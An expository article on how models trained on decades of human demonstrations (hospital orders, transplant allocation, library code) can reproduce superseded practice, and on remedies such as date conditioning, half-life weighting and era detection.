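# Learning from human demonstrations that span decades of changing practice

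## What a model learns from demonstrations made in different eras

Many machine-learning systems learn a task by copying people who already do it. They usually learn from records made for some other purpose, such as the orders doctors entered for their patients or the code programmers published. These records often span years or decades, during which practice changed. Doctors adopted new drugs and abandoned old ones, and legislatures amended the statutes that lawyers cite. A model trained on the whole record learns from all of those periods at once, and unless something in the data distinguishes them, it can reproduce methods that the field has since replaced.

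### Copying actions and copying judgments

Imitation learning trains a model to choose what a demonstrator chose in the same situation. Each example pairs a state, which is the situation as the records describe it, with the action an expert took there. The model uses many such pairs to learn a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in every state. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces the simplest form, behavioural cloning, back to the late 1980s. Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the right answer. The first and largest stage of a language model's training works the same way. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. A demonstration is therefore any recorded human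 action or text that a model learns to reproduce.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that imitation learning, with some exceptions, aims to replicate the expert rather than find a better strategy. If the expert prescribed a drug that doctors have since stopped prescribing, a perfect imitator prescribes it too.

Preference learning uses judgments instead of actions. A person compares two outputs, such as two answers from a chatbot, and marks the better one. The model learns a score u for each output from many comparisons, usually by assuming that people prefer a to b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs.

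Both kinds of data were made at a particular time, even if nobody recorded the date. An era is a period when a field's accepted practice stayed roughly the same, and a superseded practice is a method, rule or convention that the field has since replaced. Eras can be short. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang et al., 2024) gives the example of a least-squares function in PyTorch, a popular deep-learning library. PyTorch's maintainers told users to replace `torch.gels()` with `torch.lstsq()` in August 2019, and to replace that with `torch.linalg.lstsq()` in June 2021. Public code therefore contains three versions of essentially the same line, one from each era.

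### The mixture

Suppose a model trains on the pooled record without the dates. For any situation, training pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in which the various actions occur in the data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, derive the exact result for an idealised learner with unlimited data: the policy that minimises cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is the average of the demonstrators' own policies. Their version weights all demonstrators equally. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, let the weights vary with the situation, because some people meet some situations more often than others do. With eras in place of individual demonstrators, the formula reads:

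p(a|x) = Σ_e w_e(x) · π_e(a|x)

Here π_e(a|x) is the probability that a practitioner of era e takes action a in situation x, and w_e(x) is that era's share of the examples that resemble x. The weights add up to one. An era with more records of such situations gets more weight, regardless of how good its practice was.

Suppose a hospital has ten years of records, the same number each year, and its doctors switched from an old treatment to a new one after year seven. If a patient's chart gives no hint of the date, the old era has weight 0.7 and the new era 0.3. A model that samples its action from these probabilities chooses the old treatment 70% of the time. A model that takes the most likely action always chooses the old treatment, which every doctor in the hospital stopped using three years ago. If the old treatment works for 80 in 100 patients and the new one for 90, the model that samples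 gets 83 good results per 100 patients, and the model that takes the most likely action gets 80.

Most deployed systems fall between these two. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option. In the usual form, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns a 70/30 split into about 84/16.

If the hospital adds the same number of records each year, the model's most likely action changes only once the new treatment has been standard for more than seven years, because only then do the new records outnumber the old ones. If the number added rose by a fifth each year, the change would come sooner, since the last three years would already hold slightly more than half of the ten-year total.

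Choosing the likeliest action often improves an imitator. Zhang and colleagues trained one chess model on games between players rated no higher than 1000 and another on games between players rated no higher than 1300. At a temperature near zero, both models played at about 1500. Low temperature acts as a majority vote, and weak players make different blunders, so the blunders cancel out. Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with simulated experts: a model that learned from 100 of them, each right about only a fifth of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But the vote depends on the errors being independent, and Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions. A superseded practice is an extreme case because nearly everyone in its era followed it deliberately, so a model that chooses the likeliest action will keep following it.

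A model trained on pooled preferences behaves much like the second hospital model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the model's input. One of its examples is a model that ignores the date of each comparison. If 70% of the comparisons come from a time when people preferred the old style of answer, the old style gets the higher score, and a chatbot that maximises the score will never use the new one.

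With more than two options, the model can favor an answer that neither era ranked first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. Suppose six comparisons in ten come from an era that ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and the other four come from an era that ranks them D, B, C, A. On average, A beats 1.8 of the other three answers, B beats 2, C beats 1 and D beats 1.2, so the model ranks B first.

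### Dates as inputs, and situations that look old

The formula also shows that including the date in the situation x separates the eras' policies. All the examples that resemble a patient admitted in year nine then come from the new era, so the new era's weight goes to one and the old era's goes to zero. Date conditioning relies on this separation. It attaches a date to each training example so that a user can later ask for a chosen year. Someone has to supply the current date when the model is used.

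When records have no dates, or their dates don't match the changes in practice, developers can try era detection, which means working out a demonstration's era from its date, its content or a change in behaviour. Time-aware weighting leaves the eras mixed but gives newer demonstrations more influence in training, often by setting a half-life, the age at which a demonstration's weight falls to half. In the hospital example, the most likely action would change only if each new record had more than two and a third times the weight of an old one.

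Even without a date, a situation usually contains clues to its era. Suppose a phrase appears four times as often in charts from the old era as in charts from the new. When a new patient's chart contains that phrase, the odds of old to new go from 7:3 to 28:3, and a sampling model follows the old practice 90% of the time. If the phrase is instead four times as common in the new era, that figure falls to 37%, and the new practice becomes the more likely action. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect language models to behave this way. To predict the next word in a long document, a model has to infer what sort of document it is, and it makes the same inference about any prompt a user types. It plausibly infers the era of the text too.

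Wang and colleagues measured the effect in code. They collected 145 pairs of old and replacement functions from eight Python libraries and found 28,125 real program functions that used one or the other. They cut each program function off just before the call and had seven language models of the time write the next line, always choosing the most likely token. When the original code had used the old function, the models chose the old function in 70–90% of the cases where they chose either of the two. When the original code had used the replacement, they chose the old function in 9–18% of such cases. The surrounding lines contained no date, but variable names and neighbouring calls were enough to produce this difference.

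Two things weaken this evidence slightly. The models produced one of the two functions in only 9–23% of all completions, so the rates describe a minority of the output. The test code also came from public repositories like those the models had trained on, so part of the effect may come from memory of particular files. Still, the gap is large enough that it is hard to explain without some influence from context. That influence is sometimes useful, because a program that has to run on an old version of a library needs the old function.

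### Three failures with the same symptom

A model might recommend a superseded practice for any of three reasons, and each has a different remedy. The most obvious is that its information is out of date.

The model may never have seen the new practice because the change came after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 270 library changes released after December 2023, later than the cutoffs of the 11 models it examines. More training would supply the missing knowledge, and in principle a description of the change in the prompt would too. Given only a short description, the models adopted the change in 74.64% of cases on average, and 42.55% of the resulting programs ran. With full documentation, 66.36% ran.

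Reliance on old functions explains only part of that shortfall. Among the cases where a model ignored the update, 16.4% involved the old function and 42.1% left out the updated function altogether. More than a third of the 270 changes were new functions with no predecessor. The models were also small or ageing, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so the rates are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

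Alternatively, the new practice is in the training data but too rare to outweigh the old one, as in the ten-year hospital example. The remedy is to change the balance by giving newer examples more weight or removing old ones. Looking up the current rule and putting it in the prompt may also help, even though the model was already trained on that information.

A model may also have learned the new practice but not use it. It can name the current treatment when asked directly, yet write the old one when asked to draft an order. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated stored facts from usable ones in 13 models. It counted a fact as stored if a model could produce it when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed.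 The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

Models did worst on rare facts, mainly because they failed to recall them. The strongest models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points. Some of what looks like rarity in the data may therefore be a failure of recall. This argument is indirect because Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that do not change over time. Their test therefore doesn't cover superseded practices, where a formerly correct answer competes with the current one.

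The difference between these last two failures can be small. The hospital model gives the new treatment a probability of 30%, but never prescribes it because it always takes the most likely action.

### Later and better

So far we have assumed that the new treatment is better. The records do not guarantee this, and their dates establish only when someone acted. Showing that a later treatment is better requires evidence about results from outside the sequence of demonstrations.

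Blood glucose control in intensive care is a well-documented case of changing practice. In 2001, a trial of 1,548 patients at a single centre found that using insulin to hold blood glucose within a tight, near-normal range reduced deaths. A second trial at the same centre found less illness but no fewer deaths. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* (Adigbli, Yang and colleagues, 2023) recounts that professional bodies recommended the practice anyway and hospitals took it up quickly. *Intensive insulin therapy and mortality in critically ill patients* (Treggiari, Karir and colleagues, 2008) described it as widely adopted around the world, with only one randomised trial showing unequivocal benefit. In 2009, the NICE-SUGAR trial of 6,104 patients in 42 units found that tight control increased deaths. Pooled analyses since then show no clear benefit, and provisional results from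 a large Belgian trial, released in 2023, showed neither benefit nor harm.

An imitator trained in 2008 on the records of a hospital that had adopted tight glycaemic control would have learned the practice, and time-aware weighting would have reinforced it. Dates alone would not have sorted the world's records into eras, because a patient's treatment in 2008 also depended on the country. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that intensive care units in those two countries never adopted tight control before NICE-SUGAR, despite the recommendations of the time.

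Research on demonstrators of mixed skill shows the same gap between sorting demonstrations and judging which are better. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) observe in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that standard methods treat all demonstrators alike and so absorb the weaknesses of the poorer ones. Some more robust methods assume that most demonstrations are good, which fails for any practice that changed recently. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Imitating the Imperfect*. Their algorithm is trained to predict which demonstrator each action came from, and it uses the differences between demonstrators to split the actions into two groups. In tests on simulated robots, with demonstrators ranging from 10% to 90% expert, it estimated each demonstrator's expertise almost perfectly.

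The algorithm cannot determine from the data which group is the good one, and it sometimes gets them exactly backwards. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check five actions, though checking just one worked about as well in their tests. Calendar years could plausibly replace demonstrators in such a scheme, since each year mixes old and new practice in different proportions, but somebody would still have to say which practice was right.

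### An early warning from medicine

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) lists the potential to "reinforce outmoded practice" among the medium-term risks of clinical machine learning. It was published before hospitals had many systems that could do this. The paper compares machine learning systems that recommend treatments with older decision support, which runs on rules that people write. When regulators issue a drug safety alert, someone can edit the rule the same day. A learned system has to be retrained, and after a radical change in practice there is no data to retrain it on. In the paper's example, regulators withdraw a drug and the system cannot adapt because it has no historical data on the alternative.

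In the mixture formula, the new era's weight is zero on the day of the change, and no weighting scheme can raise it, because any multiple of zero is zero. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example retrains its model one month after the switch. It has 84 months of old records and one month of new ones, so each new record would have to count for more than 84 old ones to change the model's most likely action. The hospital could discard the old records, but the model would then have only one month of records from which to relearn everything that did not change.

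The withdrawn drug is a slightly easier case than Challen and colleagues suggest. Practice can change that fast. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice*, which followed 1,150 septic shock admissions at a London hospital between 2005 and 2013, reports that doctors there stopped using the drug rt-APC once a new trial appeared and the drug was withdrawn. But when only some patients received a drug, the records also include patients treated without it, and a hand-written rule on top of the model can block the prescription. A treatment nobody has given before is harder, because a rule that blocks the old treatment doesn't teach the model when and how to use the new one.

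Frequent retraining also carries a risk, because a model can influence the data it later learns from. Challen and colleagues describe a model that predicts a poor outlook for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative care instead of curative treatment, so the next round of data confirms the prediction. A model that imitates old practice could create a similar loop, because each time a doctor accepts its outdated suggestion, the old treatment enters the record again under a new date.

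## Hospital orders learned from four years of patient records

Researchers at Stanford ran an experiment similar to the invented ten-year hospital example, using real records. In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions* (2016), Chen, Goldstein and colleagues built a program that recommends clinical orders (the tests, drugs and scans a doctor requests through the hospital's computer system). They trained it on orders placed at Stanford University Hospital from 2009 to 2012 and checked its suggestions against orders from 2013. In 2017 the group published a fuller comparison, with nine training sets that ranged from one month of records to all four years.

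### One recent month against one old year

The program works like an online shop's list of what other customers also bought. For each pair of items in the records, such as a pneumonia diagnosis and a blood culture, it counts the patients who had both within 24 hours. It then divides that count by the number of patients who had the first item to estimate how often the second goes with it. The 2016 version used everything in a new patient's record from the first four hours to rank 1,270 possible orders. The researchers compared this ranking with what doctors ordered over the next 24 hours. The counts don't separate one year from another, so a program that learns from several years at once reproduces a pooled average like the one in the mixture formula.

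The 2017 study scored each training set by ROC AUC, precision and recall. ROC AUC is the probability that, given a random order the doctor placed and a random one the doctor did not, the program ranks the placed order higher. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Precision is the share of the program's suggestions that the doctor went on to order, and recall is the share of the doctor's orders that appeared among the suggestions. The study also scored the hospital's order sets, which are checklists that staff write for common situations such as a pneumonia admission.

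| Source of the suggestions | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of 2012 records | 0.91 | 27% | 52% |
| Twelve months of 2009 records | 0.88 | 22% | 43% |
| Order sets written by staff | 0.81 | 16% | 35% |

Learning hospital orders from one recent month of records worked better than learning them from a full year of records from three years earlier. Pooling all four years did no better than using 2012 alone, unless each record's weight decayed with age. The half-life that worked was about four months.

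In the 2016 study, most of the misses had nothing to do with old data. A program that learned from 2012 records had a precision of 36.8% in its top ten suggestions, against 29.8% for one that learned from 2009 records. (The 2009 figure is higher than in the 2017 study, so the numbers are only comparable within each study.) Even a program that learned from 2013, the test year, reached only 38.0%, because doctors differ in what they order and the first four hours of a record leave a lot out.

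As the data aged, predictions of unusual orders worsened much faster than predictions of common ones. When Chen and colleagues gave rare orders more credit in computing recall, it was 13.4% with 2012 data but 2.4% with 2009 data. Part of this drop may reflect relabelling. For example, the hospital replaced one respiratory virus test with another during these years, and a program that suggests the old test gets no credit even though the medical decision is the same.

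Models that predict what will happen to a patient seem to lose accuracy more slowly as their training data ages than models that predict doctors' orders. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested this on deaths in 2018 at public hospitals in Hong Kong. A model trained on 2017 records scored an AUC of 0.878, and one trained on 2008 records still scored 0.852. That is a drop of less than 0.03 from going back nine years, while at Stanford going back three years led to a drop of slightly more than 0.03. In *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, accuracy rose as the researchers added older months of data, then levelled off after about a year. The hospitals and tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the contrast makes sense because doctors can change what they order within months, while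 the signs that a patient is dying change much less.

### Where practice moved

Chen and colleagues also measured which diagnoses had the least stable practice. For each common diagnosis, they ranked the orders most strongly associated with it in 2009 and again in 2012, then compared the two lists with a measure called rank-biased overlap. At each depth k, let A_k be the fraction of items that the two top-k lists share. The measure is a weighted average of these fractions:

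RBO = (1 − p) · Σ_k p^(k−1) · A_k

The sum runs over all depths, and the researchers set p to 0.98. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Because the weights shrink with depth, a disagreement near the top of the lists lowers the score more than one further down.

Planned treatments were the most stable. Chemotherapy admissions scored 0.67, and their two lists shared eight of the top ten orders. Obesity admissions, which included weight-loss surgery, scored 0.63. Pneumonia scored 0.35, and joint pain scored 0.29, which tied for the lowest of the 43 diagnostic categories.

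The pneumonia lists differ largely because of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. That year, doctors were isolating patients, testing for influenza and prescribing the antiviral oseltamivir. By 2012 the pandemic had passed and antibiotics for ordinary pneumonia dominated. The 2009 orders were written for a different situation, so it would be a mistake to call them superseded. They might be the hospital's most useful records in another influenza pandemic, but a short half-life would have reduced their weight to almost nothing by then.

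Joint pain is harder to interpret. In 2009 the typical orders were tests to find the cause of arthritis. In 2012 they included an intravenous opioid and several laxatives, which doctors give because opioids cause constipation. Treatment may have changed, but the mix of patients may have changed too, since "joint pain" covers everything from a planned operation to a suspected infection. Staff turnover could also matter, since between 29% and 41% of the clinicians placing orders in any year had not done so the year before.

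The program predicted orders better for diagnoses with more stable practice (correlation 0.63). That fits the idea that changes in practice make old data less useful, but it doesn't prove it, because orders for vague complaints such as malaise would be hard to predict even if practice never changed.

### What a half-life costs

Under half-life weighting, a record of a given age gets the weight

w = 2^(−age/h)

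where h is the half-life. The same formula can weight the comparisons used in preference learning. With a half-life of four months, a one-year-old record counts for an eighth of a new one, and a three-year-old record for one part in 512.

In the ten-year hospital example, the old treatment made up 70% of the record. With a half-life of two years, and ages running from 0 for the newest year to 9 for the oldest, the three years of new practice get weights of 1, 0.71 and 0.5, which add up to 2.21. The weights for all ten years add up to 3.31. The old treatment's share therefore falls to about 33%, and a model that takes the most likely action chooses the new treatment. It would do so with any half-life shorter than about 3.8 years.

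The cost is that the model has less data for everything that stayed the same. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give equally precise estimates:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

With a two-year half-life, ten years of records are worth about 5.5. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the error in a typical estimate grows by about 35%. Shorter half-lives remove more of the old practice but cost more data:

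| Half-life | Old treatment's share of the weight | Effective years of records |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 70% | 10 |
| 5 years | 55% | 8.7 |
| 2 years | 33% | 5.5 |
| 1 year | 12% | 3.0 |

Three years of records may be enough for a large hospital deciding which blood test to order for a common complaint, but losing older data could be serious for a rare disease with five patients a year. A single half-life is therefore a compromise between diagnoses. The overlap scores suggest setting it separately for each, since chemotherapy orders from three years ago are still informative, while pneumonia orders from a pandemic year mostly are not.

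The half-life h also determines how quickly a model responds to a sudden change. In a long record that grows at a steady rate, records younger than t hold a share 1 − 2^(−t/h) of the total weight, so the new practice becomes the most likely action one half-life after doctors switch. With Stanford's four-month half-life, the model would keep recommending the old treatment for four months after every doctor had abandoned it. With equal weights, the model at the ten-year hospital would have taken seven years to recommend the new treatment.

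Stanford's four-month half-life gives little weight to old data. In a steady stream of records, the most recent year holds 87.5% of the weight, the effective sample is about 11.5 months of records, and their weighted average age is 5.8 months. Keeping only the last year, with every record weighted equally, gives an effective sample of 12 months and an average age of six, so one would expect only a small gain from using the half-life instead. The best half-life could be quite different at another hospital, or for a model that learns more than pairwise counts.

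### Predicting doctors and treating patients

These scores measure how well a program predicts what doctors did next, not whether patients did well. Chen and colleagues caution that common orders are not necessarily good ones. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective. Choosing a treatment requires weighing how good its possible results would be for the patient, and the imitation objective has no term for that. Copying clinicians may still lead to good treatment if the clinicians followed good evidence, and departing from standard practice has its own risks.

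This limit affects the comparison between old and recent data. A program tested in 2008 at a hospital that practised tight glucose control would have scored worse for leaving out insulin. Programs trained on recent data score better on such a test whenever practice moves in a consistent direction, whether or not the change is right.

It also makes the comparison with order sets less fair. Staff write order sets to guide doctors, so a set that recommends something new will predict doctors' orders poorly until they adopt it. The low scores show that doctors often ordered things outside the sets. This could be because the sets were bad, the patients needed something else, or the doctors ignored good advice.

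In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) combined predictions learned from patient records with order sets, the checklists doctors use to place orders. They trained a neural network on Stanford records from before 2011 and tested it on records from after 2011. Its suggestions had about twice the precision of order sets (32% against 15%) at nearly the same recall. They also trained a version to predict which existing order set a doctor would open. That version could help when practice changes, because staff can edit a checklist the day a guideline changes and the network will still direct doctors to it. It would still need retraining if doctors should be using a different checklist.

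### Choosing whose orders to copy

If newer orders are not always better, a hospital could instead learn from the doctors whose patients do best. The Stanford group tried this in 2018 with records from 2010 to 2013. For each of 1,822 clinicians, the researchers compared the number of patient deaths within 30 days with the number expected, then classed 397 as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality. They trained separate recommenders on the patients of each group and on those of all clinicians, whom they called the crowd.

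This time the researchers also scored the recommendations against clinical practice guidelines, so a recommender could do well without matching what Stanford's doctors had ordered. Across six common diagnoses, the crowd's recommender had an AUC of 0.86–0.91, the low-mortality group's had 0.79–0.84, and order sets had 0.65–0.77. When the researchers instead used the orders of patients who had done better than expected, the crowd's recommender again had the higher average AUC, 0.91 against 0.87.

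The crowd's recommender had the advantage, though, of learning from 5,230 patients, while the low-mortality one learned from 1,046. The researchers described the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, since selected doctors may set a better example, but using fewer doctors makes the estimates noisier. The result suggests that a hospital of this size should not discard four-fifths of its data to copy a favoured group, though that group may still have practised better. Death rates are also a noisy way to judge individual doctors, because a hospital patient usually sees several and most patients survive whoever treats them.

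Selection by outcome also fails when every doctor in the hospital gives an outdated treatment, because the doctors with the lowest death rates give it too. The method compares doctors with their contemporaries, so it can only find a better practice that some of them already follow. It is most useful during a transition, when some doctors have adopted the new treatment and others have not. Even then, it needs enough patients to separate the effect of the new treatment from other differences between those doctors.

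### A primary care model from 2026

In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) applied imitation learning on a much larger scale. They trained a neural network on 508,524 visits by patients aged 65 and over at Penn Medicine, a US health system, from July 2015 to June 2021. For each visit, the network predicts which of 669 diagnoses a clinician would record and which of 1,000 orders the clinician would place. The researchers validated it on visits from the following year and tested it on 104,799 visits from July 2022 to June 2023.

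The time gap between the training and test data makes the test a realistic check of how well the model handles change, because a deployed model always works on patients who arrive after its training data ends. But the gap doesn't help the model adapt, and the paper describes no weighting by date. The inputs it lists, such as symptoms, laboratory results and medications, don't include the calendar date either. If visits were spread evenly over the six years, the average training visit took place about four and a half years before the average test visit. Streiffer and colleagues acknowledge that new tests and changing practice may make the model less reliable over time, and recommend re-evaluating it periodically.

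The network predicted diagnoses with a near-perfect AUC of 0.995 when common diagnoses counted for more, and 0.896 when every diagnosis counted equally. Much of this accuracy came from conditions already in the patient's record. Removing earlier diagnoses from the input cut the equally weighted AUC to 0.651. The network predicted orders less accurately, with an AUC of 0.812 when common orders counted for more.

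The researchers then asked ten primary care clinicians to review 799 visits. Each reviewer saw a list of diagnoses and orders without knowing whether it came from a model or from the clinician who had treated the patient. Reviewers marked the items they disagreed with and added any they thought were missing. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a margin of one more objection per visit for the model than for the treating clinicians. The main model's diagnoses were within that margin, with about 0.3 more objections per visit, but its orders exceeded it, with about 1.3 more.

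Those objections have simpler explanations than outdated orders, though outdated orders might account for some of them. The model typically listed six orders where clinicians had placed four, and a reviewer could object to a laboratory test because local clinicians usually ordered an equivalent one. The reviewers were also judging whether the orders agreed with their own practice. Their verdict is closer to a judgment of quality than a prediction score is, but it would miss a mistaken belief that every clinician shares.

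Streiffer and colleagues also selected demonstrators, but by reputation. They asked clinicians to name colleagues who were especially good at diagnosis, identified 25 from the 93 responses, and trained the model further on those clinicians' visits. With every item counting equally, the AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.823 for diagnoses and from 0.786 to 0.662 for orders. The blinded reviewers found no significant difference between the two models. As at Stanford, the selected group supplied far less data than the whole, and its patients may have been more complicated.

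The study did not vary the training years, so it is unclear whether the oldest visits helped or hurt. Training the same network on only the last of the six years and testing it on the same 104,799 visits would help settle the question. In the equivalent test at Stanford, the older records added nothing when given equal weight.

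## Liver transplant decisions and other demonstrators who improve

Old records show how practice was changing, so they can be useful even when copying the decisions in them would be a mistake. If doctors gave a blood test more weight every year, a model could learn both the average weight and the trend. Inverse reinforcement learning, a natural tool for this, infers the aim behind a series of choices and expresses it as a reward, a number for how good each action is in each situation. Standard versions assume that the demonstrator already pursues the aim well, but some newer ones assume the demonstrator is still learning.

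*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) applies this idea to liver transplants. When a donor liver arrives, someone must choose which waiting patient receives it. The paper treats this as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a decision-maker sees several options, picks one, learns how good it was, and then faces new options that don't depend on the earlier choice. The inverse problem is to work out from the choices alone what the decision-maker believed at each point.

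### A model of a doctor who learns

Each possible match between the liver and a patient a has a list of features x(a), such as the patient's age and test results. The average reward from a match is a weighted sum of its features:

R(a) = ρ · x(a) = Σ_i ρ_i · x_i(a)

The true weights ρ say how much each feature really matters. The doctor doesn't know them, but has a belief about them, which the model represents as a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ_t and covariance S_t. After a transplant, the doctor perceives a reward r_t, which is the average reward plus random noise with variance σ², and updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

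S_{t+1}⁻¹ = S_t⁻¹ + x xᵀ / σ²

μ_{t+1} = S_{t+1} (S_t⁻¹ μ_t + r_t x / σ²)

Here x is the feature list of the chosen match. Suppose the list has only one feature, which always equals 1, and the doctor's belief about its weight starts with mean 0 and variance 1. If σ² is 1 and the doctor perceives a reward of 1, the mean moves to 0.5. A second reward of 1 moves it only to 0.67, because the doctor is now more certain.

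For each liver, the doctor draws one set of weights ρ_t from the current belief and gives the liver to patient a with probability

P(a) = exp(α ρ_t · x(a)) / Σ_b exp(α ρ_t · x(b))

This soft choice rule makes better matches more likely, but not certain. With α = 20, the value used in the researchers' simulations, a patient who scores 0.1 higher than the only alternative gets the liver 88% of the time.

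The records show the features and the choices but not the rewards, which are the doctor's private impressions of how well each match worked. The method has to infer them. It starts by guessing the true weights and the doctor's initial belief, then draws a plausible series of rewards. Those rewards determine the doctor's belief at every later date. From each belief, the method draws candidate weights and favours those that make the doctor's actual choice likely. It uses these weights to draw a better series of rewards, and repeats the cycle many times. It then adjusts its original guesses to better fit the sampled histories, and starts again.

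This can work because the model links the choices to the hidden rewards. If doctors increasingly chose patients with a high value on some test, those matches had probably turned out better than the doctors expected. The test's true weight is then probably even higher than the doctors most recently believed. The method estimates both the doctors' beliefs at each date and the weights those beliefs are moving towards.

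A second version doesn't assume anything about how doctors learn. It treats each belief as the previous one plus a small random change, so the inferred beliefs change smoothly unless the choices are strong evidence of a jump. It can track changes from any cause, including a new rule, but it can't estimate the true weights because it doesn't model where the beliefs are heading.

### What the liver records show

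Hüyük and colleagues ran the second version on US transplant records from 1995 to 2020. They sampled 2,500 donor livers and compared each recipient with two other patients waiting at the time. The eight features included age, blood-group mismatch and three laboratory results: creatinine (a measure of kidney function), INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) and bilirubin (a pigment that builds up when the liver fails). They calculated each feature's relative importance by dividing the size of its weight by the total size of all eight weights.

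INR and creatinine were among the least important features in 2000. They gained importance over the following years, lost some towards the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015. These turns match known changes in policy. In 2002, the transplant system introduced a severity score called MELD, which gives INR and creatinine the most weight:

9.57 log(creatinine) + 11.2 log(INR) + 3.78 log(bilirubin)

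Over time, more patients received "exception points", which gave them priority for conditions that the score doesn't capture, such as liver cancer. That would make the laboratory results less important. In 2015, a cap on exception points took effect.

The method received no information about these policies, so the match is good evidence that it can detect changes in practice. Unlike the lists of common orders that the Stanford group compared, the method models each choice among particular patients, so a change in how sick the patients are doesn't automatically look like a change in priorities.

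The explanations are less secure than the trends. Hüyük and colleagues say users should decide which changes to look for before running the method, and they warn against searching afterward for events that fit. INR and creatinine are in MELD's formula, so they should gain importance. But bilirubin is also in the formula, and its importance didn't rise until 2008. The researchers suggest that its smaller weight in the score may have delayed the effect, which is plausible but is the kind of after-the-fact explanation they warn about.

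The eight features also omit waiting time, which was the main factor in allocating livers before MELD, so the analysis couldn't show it losing importance. They omit liver cancer too, so the fall in INR's importance might mean only that more patients received livers because of cancer, while doctors' views about INR stayed the same.

The analysis also doesn't show that allocation got better. The second version doesn't estimate the true weights, and the researchers didn't use data on which patients survived.

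### Finding eras in simulated decisions

Nobody knows what the real doctors believed, so Hüyük and colleagues measured accuracy with simulated doctors. They took features from 500 real donor livers and set the true weights by fitting a regression to patients' survival times. The table gives the average error in the estimated beliefs, summed over the eight weights, for four of the seven kinds of simulated doctor.

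| Method | Learns by Bayes' rule | Changes suddenly | Improves steadily | Improves, then regresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all features | 0.395 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| One fixed belief throughout | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.165 | 0.154 |
| Five eras with detected boundaries | 0.334 | 0.294 | 0.282 | 0.278 |
| Model of a learning doctor | 0.140 | 0.234 | 0.153 | 0.147 |
| Smooth change only | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.140 |

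Dividing the record into eras did worse than assuming that the doctor never changed, even when the doctor did change suddenly. Each era had only about 100 decisions, and the method estimated each era from scratch. Half-life weighting has a similar problem. The smooth version avoids much of this problem because it shares information between neighbouring decisions.

Era detection works better when the change is large and the record is long. In another test with 2,500 decisions, the simulated doctors chose patients by waiting time, switched to MELD for the middle third of the record, and then switched back. Assuming one fixed belief gave an error of 1.158. Using five eras of equal length reduced the error to 0.591, and using five eras with detected boundaries reduced it to 0.310. The smooth version had nearly the same error, 0.308.

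In this kind of case, a developer could find the boundaries between eras from behaviour alone and train an imitator on the latest era. The decisions have to be in order, but their exact dates can be missing. In the three-part example, the latest era is a return to the oldest practice, and the developer can't tell from the boundaries whether that return was a mistake.

### Going beyond the last demonstration

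If the changes in someone's behaviour reveal what they are trying to achieve, a model could pursue that aim further than they did. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, give the example of Bob, who watches Alice learn a board game against her grandfather. Bob doesn't speak their language, and nobody explains the rules. By noticing which moves Alice gives up and which she adopts, he might work out the goal of the game and eventually beat them both.

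Their method compares two successive policies, π₁ and π₂. It assumes that the learner estimates the long-run value Q(s,a) of each action a in state s under the old policy, then moves to a new policy that favours the more valuable actions:

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the new policy is. Jacq and colleagues prove that an observer can reverse this step and recover a reward:

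r(s,a) = τ ln π₂(a|s) + τγ E[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))]

The first term turns the new policy's probabilities back into values. The second corrects for the part of an action's value that comes from later rewards. It measures how much the two policies differ at each possible next state s′ (the KL divergence), averages over those states, and discounts the result by γ. The recovered reward may differ from the true one, but both have the same best policy.

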